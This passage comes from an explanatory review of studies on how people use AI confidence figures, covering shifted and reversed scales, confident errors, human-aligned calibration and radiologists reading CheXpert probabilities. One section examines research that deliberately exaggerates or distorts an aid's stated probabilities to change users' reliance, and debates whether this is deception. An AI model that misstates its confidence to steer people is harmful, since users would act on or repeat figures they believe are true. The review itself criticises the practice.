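An operator who learns an aid's average reliability has one number to adjust. Learning what each level of confidence means is harder, because a participant sees only one level at a time and has to generalise to the rest. Li and Steyvers model this as learning a straight line on the log-odds scale:

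log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here c is the stated probability and v is the participant's own estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The intercept b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the estimate at every stated probability. The slope w is sensitivity to the stated probability. Someone whose estimate always equals the stated probability has b = 0 and w = 1.

After each trial the participant adjusts both numbers by a version of the delta rule from the vessel task, where the outcome g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

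new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c/(1 − c))

The learning rates α and β each take one value after a right answer and another after a wrong one. With the starting values of b and w, that makes six numbers to estimate for each participant.

Participants began with b (trust) and w (sensitivity) both at about 0.6, so they thought the AI was right about 65% of the time when it displayed 50%. Suppose a participant in the overconfidence condition sees a stated 70% and estimates 75%. The AI is wrong, so the error is −0.75. After a wrong answer, the average rates in that condition are 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so b falls to 0.25 and w barely changes. The next time the AI displays 70%, she estimates 68%. If the AI then displays 90% and is right, the rates are 0.29 for trust and 0.55 for sensitivity, and most of the change is in w, which rises from 0.57 to 0.79.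 She is now more sceptical overall and more attentive to differences between the displayed figures, and both changes help.

The pattern reversed in the underconfidence condition, where trust changed most after right answers and sensitivity changed most after wrong ones. Li and Steyvers interpret this as a preference for the most informative feedback.

By the last trial, w had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in all three conditions that preserved the order, while b had moved to −1.9 for overconfidence and 2.5 for underconfidence. These were still far from the ideal values, which were 8 for w and, respectively, −8 and 8 for b. Participants did well despite this because the task only required a cut-off, the stated probability above which to judge the answer right. The model puts the cut-off where v is 50%. The learned values gave a cut-off of about 66% for the overconfident AI (ideally 73%) and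 29% for the underconfident one (ideally 27%).

Errors in the stated probability would do more harm in a task with several thresholds, because an operator who must choose between acting, checking and ignoring needs to know what the figures mean at more than one point on the scale.

The estimates of v also need caution, because Li and Steyvers asked participants only to judge right or wrong, and their model treats v as the chance that a participant answers "right". Someone who is certain that a stated 60% means 96% should answer "right" every time, not 96% of the time, and someone who hesitates or misclicks will look less sensitive than they are. The fitted curves therefore reflect both participants' beliefs and their inconsistency. The model agreed with participants' choices on 75% of trials.

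### When more confidence means less reliability

The reversed scale contained as much information as the standard one, but 44% of the people who saw it failed to learn it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged 60% or fewer of the last 20 answers correctly.

The non-learners' average slope fell from a positive value to 0.01, so by the end they were ignoring the stated probabilities. The average slope of those who succeeded fell past zero to −2.15. It seems easier to give up on a clue than to conclude that it works backwards.

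The learners' rates for sensitivity were also much higher, and more than 30 times as high after wrong answers. This difference explains less than it seems to, because the researchers defined the groups by how well people had learned. Participants had 50 trials in about nine minutes, so many of the non-learners might have learned with more practice.

A real aid is unlikely to have a completely reversed confidence scale. A more realistic danger is that its confidence is reversed for one kind of case, as when an image classifier is most confident about photographs unlike any in its training data. An operator would then have to learn two scales and know which one applied to each case.

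### After a few confident errors

A scale can also fail temporarily. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had people judge 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers. After each bet, participants saw whether the system had been right.

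For the control group, the system was right 70% of the time. The stated probability of being right was between 45% and 85% for right answers and between 20% and 55% for wrong ones. Answers above 55% were therefore always right and answers below 45% always wrong, so the probabilities were poorly calibrated, although the paper calls them calibrated. They separated right answers from wrong ones well, but differed from the actual chance of being right by about 27 points on average.

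Other groups saw the same kind of system, except that after the tenth answer it gave a run of wrong answers with stated confidence between 70% and 100%. The table covers the 19th answer onwards, by which time the system was back to normal for everyone.

| Confident errors | Average bet, to the 40th answer and after | Correct judgements, to the 40th answer and after | Total won |
|---|---|---|---|
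| 0 | 6.6¢, 6.8¢ | 92%, 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢, 6.4¢ | 87%, 88% | 188¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢, 5.3¢ | 86%, 90% | 158¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢, 5.8¢ | 72%, 84% | 118¢ |

Someone who accepted every answer marked 45% or more would have been right about 91% of the time, and the control group matched that. People who had seen five errors were nearly back to that level in the last 20 answers, but their bets hadn't recovered. At 90% accuracy, their bets of 5.3 cents earn about 4.2 cents each. The control group's bets of 6.8 cents would have earned 5.4 cents at that accuracy, and earned 5.7 cents at the group's actual accuracy. Most of the lasting loss therefore came from cautious betting rather than bad judgement.

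This caution is hard to call a mistake, because the participants had seen the system display high confidence in five wrong answers in a row and could not know that it wouldn't happen again. The caution also spread to other topics. When the errors were all about mathematics or all about trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected topic and 0.5 cents on the other.

Five right answers with stated probabilities between 10% and 40% also reduced participants' bets. The reduction was smaller than after confident errors, but later winnings fell almost as much, to 4.2 cents per answer, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that expected calibration error was almost the same for every group, since a few answers out of 60 hardly change it. A team monitoring only that measure would have missed what caused participants to bet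 less.

### When a less accurate aid helps more

If people can learn what an aid's confidence figures mean, an aid whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones might be more useful than one that is right more often. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) worked out when this is the case. They call the separation of right from wrong answers metacognitive sensitivity and measure it by the AUC or by d, the difference in mean log-odds confidence between right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The two measures are related by AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

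Suppose that an operator is right with probability h on every case and the aid with probability m, and that she follows the aid whenever its stated figure implies a chance of being right above h. Her final accuracy is then

h × [m Φ(r) + (1 − m) Φ(r + d)] + m × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(m)]/d − d/2, and logit is the log-odds. The first term covers the cases in which she decides for herself, and the second those in which she follows the aid and it is right. Calibration doesn't appear anywhere, because the formula assumes that she knows what every figure means.

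Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, each of whom had one of five aids for 100 trials. In each trial, participants judged which of four colours was most common in a three-second animation. They then saw the aid's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and learned the correct one. The last column shows the formula's result for each group's average accuracy before advice.

| Aid's accuracy | AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
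|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The aid that was right 55% of the time was no more accurate than the people using it, but it raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. People did significantly better with it than with any of the three aids that were more accurate but had a lower AUC. The aid and its users made errors on different cases often enough that they were more accurate together than either was alone, and users could tell from the aid's stated probabilities which answers to keep.

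The formula isn't a strict upper limit, because it treats all cases as equally hard for the operator. A participant could exceed it if she knew when she had seen the dots clearly. The paper defines the five aids only by accuracy and AUC, so their calibration may also have varied. Participants got feedback on every trial, so they could have corrected for any miscalibration.

Li and Steyvers also show that the advantage disappears for someone who is almost never right, just as aid B's resolution did not help the weakest operator. Designers may also rarely face such a stark choice. Among 102 variants of language models on a reading-comprehension test, accuracy and AUC had a correlation of 0.84, so the more accurate models usually had better confidence too.

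### Calibrated figures that didn't help

An older experiment used calibrated figures and found no gain in accuracy. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of them saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. The researchers checked these figures against outcomes and found a close match. They varied whether participants saw the figures, not the model's calibration or resolution.

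Participants who saw the model's confidence figures chose its prediction over their own more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others followed it at about the same rate at every confidence level. By the usual standard, the trust of those who saw the figures was better calibrated, but their final accuracy was no higher than that of the others.

Knowing the model's confidence couldn't improve decisions in this task because, on average, there was no confidence level at which participants should have preferred their own answer. With two possible answers, the model's confidence never fell below 50%, and participants were less accurate than the model even on the cases that were hardest for it. Overall, they were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that people need knowledge the model lacks. They had tried to give participants some by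 hiding marital status from the model in half of the groups, but this only lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 83%.

In the dot experiment, by contrast, when an aid with an AUC of 0.99 reported low confidence, its answer was almost certainly wrong, so a person who was right half the time could do much better than the aid. If Zhang and colleagues had let participants pay to look up the true income, the figures in their study would probably also have helped participants decide when to pay.

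### Feedback, practice and order

People plainly can correct for bad figures, but only under certain conditions.

| Experiment | Feedback | Cases per person | Did higher confidence mean more often right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | None described | 20 | Barely |
| Dots, shifted scale | After every case | 50 | Yes |
| Dots, reversed scale | After every case | 50 | No, the opposite |
| Bets on answers | After every case | 60 | Yes, except during the errors |

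Feedback is the most obvious difference, but it wouldn't have helped the people solving logic puzzles. If they had seen every solution, they would have found that high-confidence advice was right on four puzzles out of seven and low-confidence advice on four out of eight, which wouldn't have taught them how to correct the stated confidence. With feedback, people can work out what the figures mean if higher ones still go with advice that is more often right. They can also do this in principle if the order is reversed, though nearly half of the people who tried did not. If the figures are unrelated to correctness, people can at best learn to ignore them.

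Participants in these experiments learned quickly, but under unusually good conditions. In the dot task, the confidence stated for right answers barely overlapped with the confidence stated for wrong ones, and participants saw the outcome within seconds. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan showed cancer, if she hears at all. For operators like her, the most relevant result is probably from the first ten trials, when people with the overconfident AI were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

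## Rain, loans and other tasks: probabilities altered to suit the people who read them

In the puzzle and dot experiments, researchers made an aid's stated confidence misleading to see how people coped. Other researchers have altered the stated confidence to try to improve decisions. They argue that people don't take probabilities at face value when they act on them, so the figure that leads to the best decision may differ from the true probability.

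Suppose aid A is right 80% of the time and displays that figure, and an operator working alone is right 70% of the time. If she treats the 80% as if it were 68%, she will reject every recommendation and be 10 percentage points less accurate than if she had followed the aid. If A displayed 90% and she treated that as 79%, she would follow it, so the false figure would lead to a better decision. Both conversions come from a formula explained below.

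### Making advice more confident

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested probabilities altered in this way on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising American cities, spotting sarcasm in online comments and guessing incomes from census records. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. People marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice as a mark on the same slider, and could then move their own mark. The advice was presented as coming from an AI but was based on an average of earlier participants' answers. The confidence of that average was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 7.4 points.

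The researchers first collected nearly 8,000 responses to the unaltered advice. People changed their response only about half the time. Two small neural networks learned from these data to predict whether someone would move the slider, and how far. The researchers then looked for the alteration that would make the predicted final answers as good as possible. It had the form

shown probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(αL + β))

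where L is the log-odds of the original probability for the recommended answer. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 changes nothing. A larger α stretches the scale, and a larger β raises the lowest confidence that the aid can show. With both set to 1, for example, 51% becomes 74%, 70% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 96%. The best-fitting β was large, so even advice that barely favoured one answer appeared fairly confident. The order of the figures stayed the same, so the alteration worsened calibration and left resolution alone.

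In the test, 50 Americans per task saw either the original or the altered advice. Accuracy rose more with the altered advice on nearly all the tasks. The researchers then repeated two tasks in Britain, where final accuracy with the altered advice was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The gain in accuracy was significant when they combined the data from both countries. Only about 25 people in each country saw each version of a task, so the size of the gain on any one task is uncertain.

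### When exaggeration helps

The first round of data suggests why the altered advice worked.

| Task | People alone | People with original advice | The advice itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

On every task, people would have done better if they had always copied the advice. They relied on it too little, and exaggerating its probabilities made them rely on it more.

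The effect of such a push is easy to calculate if it makes people give way in an extra share s of their disagreements with the aid, whichever of them is right:

change in accuracy = s × (aid's accuracy − person's accuracy)

With s at 10%, people gain 2.6 points on paintings and 0.8 on the census task, which fits Vodrahalli and colleagues' finding that the gains were larger where the advice was more accurate. If the aid were right 60% of the time and the person 70%, the same exaggeration would lose them a point. The formula also applies to any subset of cases, so exaggeration can do harm at low confidence even if the aid is better overall. This is how the operator with the overstated aid B lost 8.75 points.

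Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their advice was generally more accurate than the people receiving it, and that they tested no experts. Experts may also give an aid too little weight, but they are more likely to have information that the aid lacks.

The way people read probabilities may not explain all of the gain. Participants were told that the advice was about 80% accurate on every task, which was too low for paintings and cities, the two tasks with the largest gains. Telling them "90%" for paintings might have had a similar effect without falsifying anything. Averages of many people's answers also tend to be underconfident, so the first part of the stretch may have made the figures more accurate.

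### Is it deception?

Vodrahalli and colleagues raise this objection and agree that their AI can mislead the user. They reply that they wanted to show the importance of modelling the user, and were not proposing a method for practical use. Later in the paper, however, they argue that the method could be deployed given an accurate enough model of human behaviour. They also describe the alteration as a nudge. In their view, people aren't good at intuitive probability, so someone who sees 70% may not fully absorb what it means, and a higher figure helps her do so.

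The nudge defence is plausible if the reader only has to pick an answer. It is much weaker if she also uses the number to decide whether a check is worth doing, or to tell a patient how likely a diagnosis is, because she would be using or repeating a false figure without knowing it was false.

Another difficulty is that users may learn how the probabilities are distorted, as people in the dot task largely did when they got feedback on every trial. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions, so their participants could not find out that the advice was overconfident. The researchers concede that they treated people as unchanging and that users might adapt. If users adapt, the benefit could disappear after a few weeks, and the designer could restore it only by exaggerating further.

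### A correction from prospect theory

Nizri and colleagues, whose rain-forecasting network appeared in the first section, took their alteration from an existing theory instead of fitting one to their own users. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed from people's choices between gambles, holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Its weighting function is

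w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ sets the amount of distortion, and γ = 1 means none. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey.

For a stated probability of 90%, 0.9^0.71 is 0.928 and 0.1^0.71 is 0.195. They add up to 1.123, which becomes 1.177 when raised to the power 1/0.71. Dividing 0.928 by 1.177 gives 0.79, so people can be expected to act on a stated 90% as if it were 79%.

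The correction runs the function backwards, to find the figure that will carry the weight of the true probability.

| True probability | Weight if shown unaltered | Figure that carries the right weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% |
| 30% | 33% | 26% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% |
| 70% | 60% | 82% |
| 90% | 79% | 97% |

The last column comes from solving the equation numerically, because the inverse has no simple formula. The approximation that Nizri and colleagues published works well in the middle of the scale but badly at the top. It turns 90% into 99.8%, and anything above about 91% into more than 100%. They presumably capped the figures above 100% before showing them.

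This correction preserves the order of the figures, as the earlier alteration did, so it damages calibration without adding resolution. Unlike the earlier alteration, it also lowers figures below about 39%.

### Five versions of the same forecast

Nizri and colleagues compared five versions of their networks' probabilities: the raw output, the calibrated output, each of these with the prospect-theory correction, and a control. The control group saw probabilities like those in the calibrated and corrected version, but the outcomes were random.

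In the rain experiment, 150 people (30 per version) imagined planning an outdoor activity on each of 20 days. They saw the chance of rain, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel, and then learned whether it had rained. In the loan experiment, 175 people (35 per version) played loan officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. In both experiments, participants also rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7 after each case.

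The main measure was the correlation between the predictions and each person's ratings over the 20 cases, averaged across the people who saw each version. Calibration alone raised this correlation marginally for rain and lowered it slightly for loans. The version that was both calibrated and corrected had the highest correlation in both experiments. For rain, it was significantly higher than every other version. For loans, it was significantly higher than all but the version that applied the correction to the raw output. Reported trust was lowest in the control group and did not differ significantly among the other four groups.

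The small effect of calibration is not very surprising, because recalibration removed an average error of about 8 points for rain and 6 for loans, which few people could notice in 20 cases. Correlation is also a poor way to detect a benefit from calibration, because it is unaffected by the general level of the ratings. Someone who is far too ready to cancel every day can have the same correlation as someone who makes sensible decisions.

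The correction, however, might raise the correlation even if prospect theory were wrong. It stretches the middle of the scale, so that the 40 points between 30% and 70% become 56. Suppose people's ratings follow the displayed figure in a straight line, with some random variation. If the correlation is 0.60 and the displayed figures become a third more spread out, the correlation rises to 0.71 only because the random variation is now smaller relative to that spread. The control group doesn't rule this out, because it differed in having outcomes that contradicted the forecasts. A better test would compare the correction with another curve that has the same amount of stretch.

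### Agreement is not accuracy

In the shorter account presented at a conference in 2026, Nizri and colleagues again conclude that the correction encourages people to align their decisions with the model's predictions. Closer agreement is only good if the model's predictions are good, and a correction that made people follow a bad model more closely would have scored just as well on this measure.

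The rain experiment couldn't have measured decision quality, because nobody had specified how bad a cancelled outing or a soaking would be. The loan experiment could have, because participants gained 10 cents for each firm decision that turned out right and lost 10 cents for each that turned out wrong, with half those amounts for hesitant decisions. The average bonus across all five groups was 31 cents, whereas someone who firmly followed a model with the network's accuracy of 81% would have expected about $1.22 from 20 loans. Participants therefore had room to improve, and comparing the bonuses for each version would have shown whether the correction helped.

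### Readers with different thresholds

γ is an average over people who weigh probabilities differently, so correcting for it can mislead some of them. If they all shared the same curve, the correction would help every reader, whatever probability she needed before acting. But a reader who already takes figures at face value will believe the probability is 82% when it is 70%. If she should act only above 75%, the correction will lead her to act when she shouldn't, a mistake the calibrated figure would have prevented.

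People can also make poor decisions for reasons other than how they weigh the probability they are given. In *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk*, Qin studied decisions about severe weather, in which people often fail to protect themselves when it would be worthwhile. Qin's model separates how likely a person thinks the event is from how likely it must be before she acts.

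In the road-salting experiments, students should have started salting at a probability of 17%, but those shown percentages described an average cut-off of 31%. The prospect-theory correction would have displayed 17% as about 10%. Students who waited for a displayed 31% would then have salted only when the true probability reached about 34%, leaving more icy roads unsalted. An alteration designed for these students would have had to raise the displayed figure instead, which would have misled any manager who already used the right threshold.

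Nizri and colleagues accept that using a standard γ is a limitation and plan to estimate it for particular tasks and populations. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest going further and correcting for each individual's biases, given a good enough model of that person. Personal corrections would answer much of the objection about averages, but two people discussing the same case would then see different probabilities for it.

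### How a calibrated figure can fail a rational user

In the arguments so far, calibrated figures lead to poor decisions because people misuse them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that this can also happen to someone who uses the figure sensibly. According to the blog post *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), too, calibration is enough for good decisions only "in a restricted sense". Someone who relies on the aid's figure alone can act whenever it passes the right threshold, but this rule can fail when she also has information of her own.

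Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether a patient has a disease. The doctor's confidence is low, medium or high, and the AI's estimate is 40%, 50% or 80%. Six of the nine possible combinations occur, all equally often. This example puts numbers to a construction in the paper's proof, and the table gives the share of patients in each combination who have the disease.

| Doctor's confidence | AI states 40% | AI states 50% | AI states 80% |
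|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For instance, the three groups it marks 40% have disease rates of 20%, 20% and 80%, which average 40%. The doctor's confidence is informative too, since the disease rate rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as she becomes more confident. If both kinds of error are equally bad, either the AI or the doctor alone would be right for 60% of the patients.

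Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision maker rational if more confidence, hers or the AI's, never makes her less inclined to act. The best a rational doctor can do here is to treat everyone except the patients for whom the AI's confidence is 40% and her own is low or medium. She is then right 70% of the time. To be right 80% of the time, she would have to treat patients when her confidence is high and the AI's is 40%, but not when her confidence is high and the AI's is 50%.

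This could happen if the 50% group included many patients with a harmless condition that the doctor mistakes for the disease and the AI rates as uncertain, and the 40% group included patients with a telling sign that only the doctor can see. A doctor who had the table could follow the odd rule. The argument is that without the table she is unlikely to discover it, because it contradicts what the figures seem to mean.

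### Aligning the figure with the user's confidence

Their remedy is a condition they call human alignment. If both the user and the AI are at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, the event must be at least as common in the first group. If the table met this condition, its percentages would never fall from left to right or from top to bottom. They fall from 80% to 20%, so the maximum alignment error is 60 percentage points.

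Some rational policy is always the best possible if alignment is perfect, and close to the best if the alignment error is small. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 2.5 times the alignment error, though this bound is weak unless the error is small.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a case of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would take the doctor's confidence into account and show 20% or 80%, whichever was true of that combination. A doctor who followed these figures would be right 80% of the time.

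The new figures are as well calibrated as the old ones, and their resolution (measured here for the disease, not for a recommendation) rises from 0.02 to 0.09 out of a possible 0.25. Unlike exaggeration, this change deceives nobody, because the aid's new probabilities incorporate information from the doctor.

This approach has drawbacks. The user must state her confidence before seeing the aid's figure, and the designer needs enough cases at every level of confidence. The new figure already includes the user's opinion, so a doctor who adjusts it towards her own view will count that view twice. Her confidence may also change. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines how people's confidence in themselves comes to match the confidence an AI displays. If that happens over months of use, a correction based on how she used to judge cases will go out of date.

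The 2023 paper offered limited evidence. It used existing data from the same four tasks as Vodrahalli and colleagues. Accuracy here is the AUC, this time for separating positive cases from negative ones.

| Task | Maximum alignment error | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1.3 points | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
| Paintings | 5.8 points | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
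| Sarcasm | 22.4 points | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Census | 29.8 points | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

People with AI did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best, and the margin was 0.3 points. But they fell short by only 0.1 points on the census task, where alignment was worst, and by the most on the paintings task, where alignment was second best. The authors advised caution and called for an experiment that varied alignment within one task.

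### A card game with a calibrated AI

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran that experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red, and rated their confidence. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. They paired each AI probability with two piles, one containing more red cards than the probability implied and the other fewer by the same amount, so the AI was calibrated by design.

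Three groups had the same AI but saw different selections of cards. The first saw a fair sample. The second saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure. The third saw a sample biased the opposite way, towards black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure and towards red cards when it was less red. Players in this group would often have been most confident of red when they had least reason to be. A fourth group saw cards selected in the same way as the third, but its AI figures had been realigned using data from 302 other players.

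| Cards shown | AI's figures | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | Original | 6 points |
| Difference exaggerated | Original | 10 points |
| Difference reversed | Original | 20 points |
| Difference reversed | Realigned | 12 points |

When players first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two best-aligned groups ended on the more likely colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Better calibration can't explain this, because the worst-aligned group had the lowest measured calibration error of the three.

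The comparison is harder to apply to designing an aid, because the researchers changed what the players knew and kept the AI the same. The AI also disagreed with players' first guesses more often in the better-aligned groups, which gave it more chances to correct a wrong guess.

A designer could realign the figures in practice, but doing so had a much smaller effect. Players with realigned figures ended on the better colour about 2 points more often than players who saw the same kind of cards with the original figures. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the players' first guess had been right, but weak when it had been wrong (odds of only 2.59 to 1 in favour of an improvement). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer corrections or more data to produce a larger effect, but they have not yet shown this.

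### Easier to learn

One result of the card game doesn't fit the original theory well. The researchers calculated the best score a rational player could have reached in each group, and poor alignment barely lowered it. Yet players' actual results differed noticeably between groups.

A possible explanation is that alignment makes a good policy easier to find. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that with perfect alignment the best policy is a set of cut-offs on the AI's confidence, one for each level of the user's confidence. If there are four levels of user confidence and twelve possible values for the AI's confidence, a user with alignment has only four cut-offs to learn, and every case at a given level of her confidence helps her find the cut-off for that level. Without alignment, she may have to learn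 the right response to each of the 48 combinations separately.

They tested this by running learning algorithms on data from two earlier studies, including the card game. An algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could lose less while learning than one without that assumption, even when alignment was imperfect, as long as a weaker form of alignment held. The algorithms received the true outcome after every case and stored all the cases. A person may not learn every outcome, and may forget cases or lose patience, so the results are better evidence of how hard the problem is than of how quickly a person would solve it.

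## Chest X-rays: radiologists given an AI system's probabilities

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers doing an unfamiliar task. Professionals have years of practice and often have information about a case that the aid lacks, either of which might help them use its probabilities well.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, using the cases of 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. The study first appeared in 2023, and its latest version dates from August 2026. The AI system was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone.

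The radiologists always saw the X-ray. For some patients they also saw the AI's probabilities, for some the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and for some both. They used a slider to give their own probability for each condition and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The experiment varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, but it did not vary the calibration or resolution of those probabilities.

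Participants first read how accurate the AI was and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. They also had to pass a quiz. One item, presumably a true statement, was that a prediction of 80% meant that 80 out of 100 cases had the condition.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists for probabilities and counted a condition as present if their average probability was above 50%. Accuracy here means agreement with those specialists. The main results cover two broad conditions: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

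### No gain on average

Judged against the opinions of the five specialists, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' unaided ones reached 0.88, so each set contained information the other lacked. When judged against the participants' pooled opinions instead, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists.

Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's, reducing the average gap from about 21 percentage points to 17. But it didn't bring them closer to the specialists' verdict, counted as 0% or 100%. Their average distance from that verdict was 22.6 points when they had neither the AI's probabilities nor the patient's history, and showing the probabilities increased the distance by 0.3 points. The margin of error makes an improvement of more than about half a point unlikely.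 Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI.

Clinical history reduced the distance by 0.9 points, so the radiologists had useful evidence that the AI lacked. Their results therefore need a different explanation than the results of Zhang and colleagues' participants, who gained nothing from a model's confidence when predicting incomes because they had too little to add to the model's predictions.

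### Near 0 and in the middle

The average hides effects that cancel out.

| AI's probability that the condition is present | Effect of showing it to radiologists |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | More accurate |
| 20% to 60% | Less accurate |
| 60% to 80% | More accurate, but not significantly |
| Above 80% | Too few cases to tell |

The first row contains the AI's most confident advice, which is that the condition is absent. The AI's probabilities helped radiologists in these cases, as expected from an aid with resolution. There is little evidence about the effect of probabilities near 100%, because few patients had them.

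It is more surprising that radiologists did worse with intermediate probabilities than they would have done without them. These probabilities carry little information, so they should have little effect on a radiologist's assessment, and a radiologist who used them correctly would do no worse on average.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the radiologist's unaided probability. The AI helped when the radiologist had been unsure and did harm when she had been confident that the condition was absent. This result is harder to interpret, because a second reading without AI could produce some of the same pattern. Very low first estimates are partly due to chance, so second estimates will tend to be higher. Sorting by the AI's probability avoids this problem because that probability doesn't change between readings.

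### How much weight the radiologists gave the AI

To explain the errors, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines the two sources:

log-odds of her final estimate = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds of her own estimate

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how often the AI gives that probability to patients with the condition divided by how often it gives it to patients without the condition. If this evidence were independent of the radiologist's own, the correct weight on each would be 1. If the two overlap, the ratio must also take account of what the radiologist already knows.

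The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own estimate. If the AI's figure was four times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it, the radiologist reacted as if it were only 1.4 times as common. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

Underweighting alone can't explain the harm. When d is 1, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough, so any decision she changes is one she should have changed.

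The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although they and the AI had analyzed the same X-ray. A model that included this error fitted their answers much better than two models that left it out.

### Counting one shadow twice

Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have a condition. The radiologist looks for a shadow on the lung. The AI detects the same shadow and also uses its texture, which she can't judge by eye.

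| X-ray | AI's probability | Patients | With the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shadow | 4% | 710 | 30 |
| Shadow, smooth texture | 25% | 160 | 40 |
| Shadow, rough texture | 62% | 130 | 80 |

The radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 41% chance of the condition, since 120 of the 290 patients with a shadow have it. She then sees the AI's estimate of 25%. She should lower hers to 25%, because the AI is calibrated and has used the texture as well as everything she saw.

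If she treats the AI as an independent witness, she will reason differently. The condition is present in only 15% of all patients, so a figure of 25% looks like evidence for it. The AI gives that figure to 40 of the 150 patients who have the condition (27%) and 120 of the 850 who don't (14%), which makes it 1.89 times as common among those who have it. She multiplies her own odds by that ratio:

(120 / 170) × 1.89 = 1.33, or a probability of 57%

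The AI's figure is above 15% only because of the shadow, which she has already counted. Counting it again raises her estimate when it should fall.

| How she uses the AI's 25% | Her final estimate |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 41% |
| Uses it correctly | 25% |
| Allows for the overlap, but with a weight of 0.26 | 37% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 57% |
| Treats it as independent, with a weight of 0.26 | 45% |

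Underweighting the AI partly offsets her double counting, since 45% is closer to the truth than 57%. Persuading radiologists to give the AI more weight without teaching them about the overlap could therefore make some of their estimates worse.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for this pattern by sorting the unaided readings by the effect double counting would have. Negative numbers in the table mean the radiologists came closer to the specialists' verdict.

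| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change | Change with correct use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, average about +0.2 points, which is almost no gain. Correct use would have gained nearly 8 points, though not all of that would have come from the AI, because the benchmark for correct use also corrects miscalibration in the radiologists' own figures.

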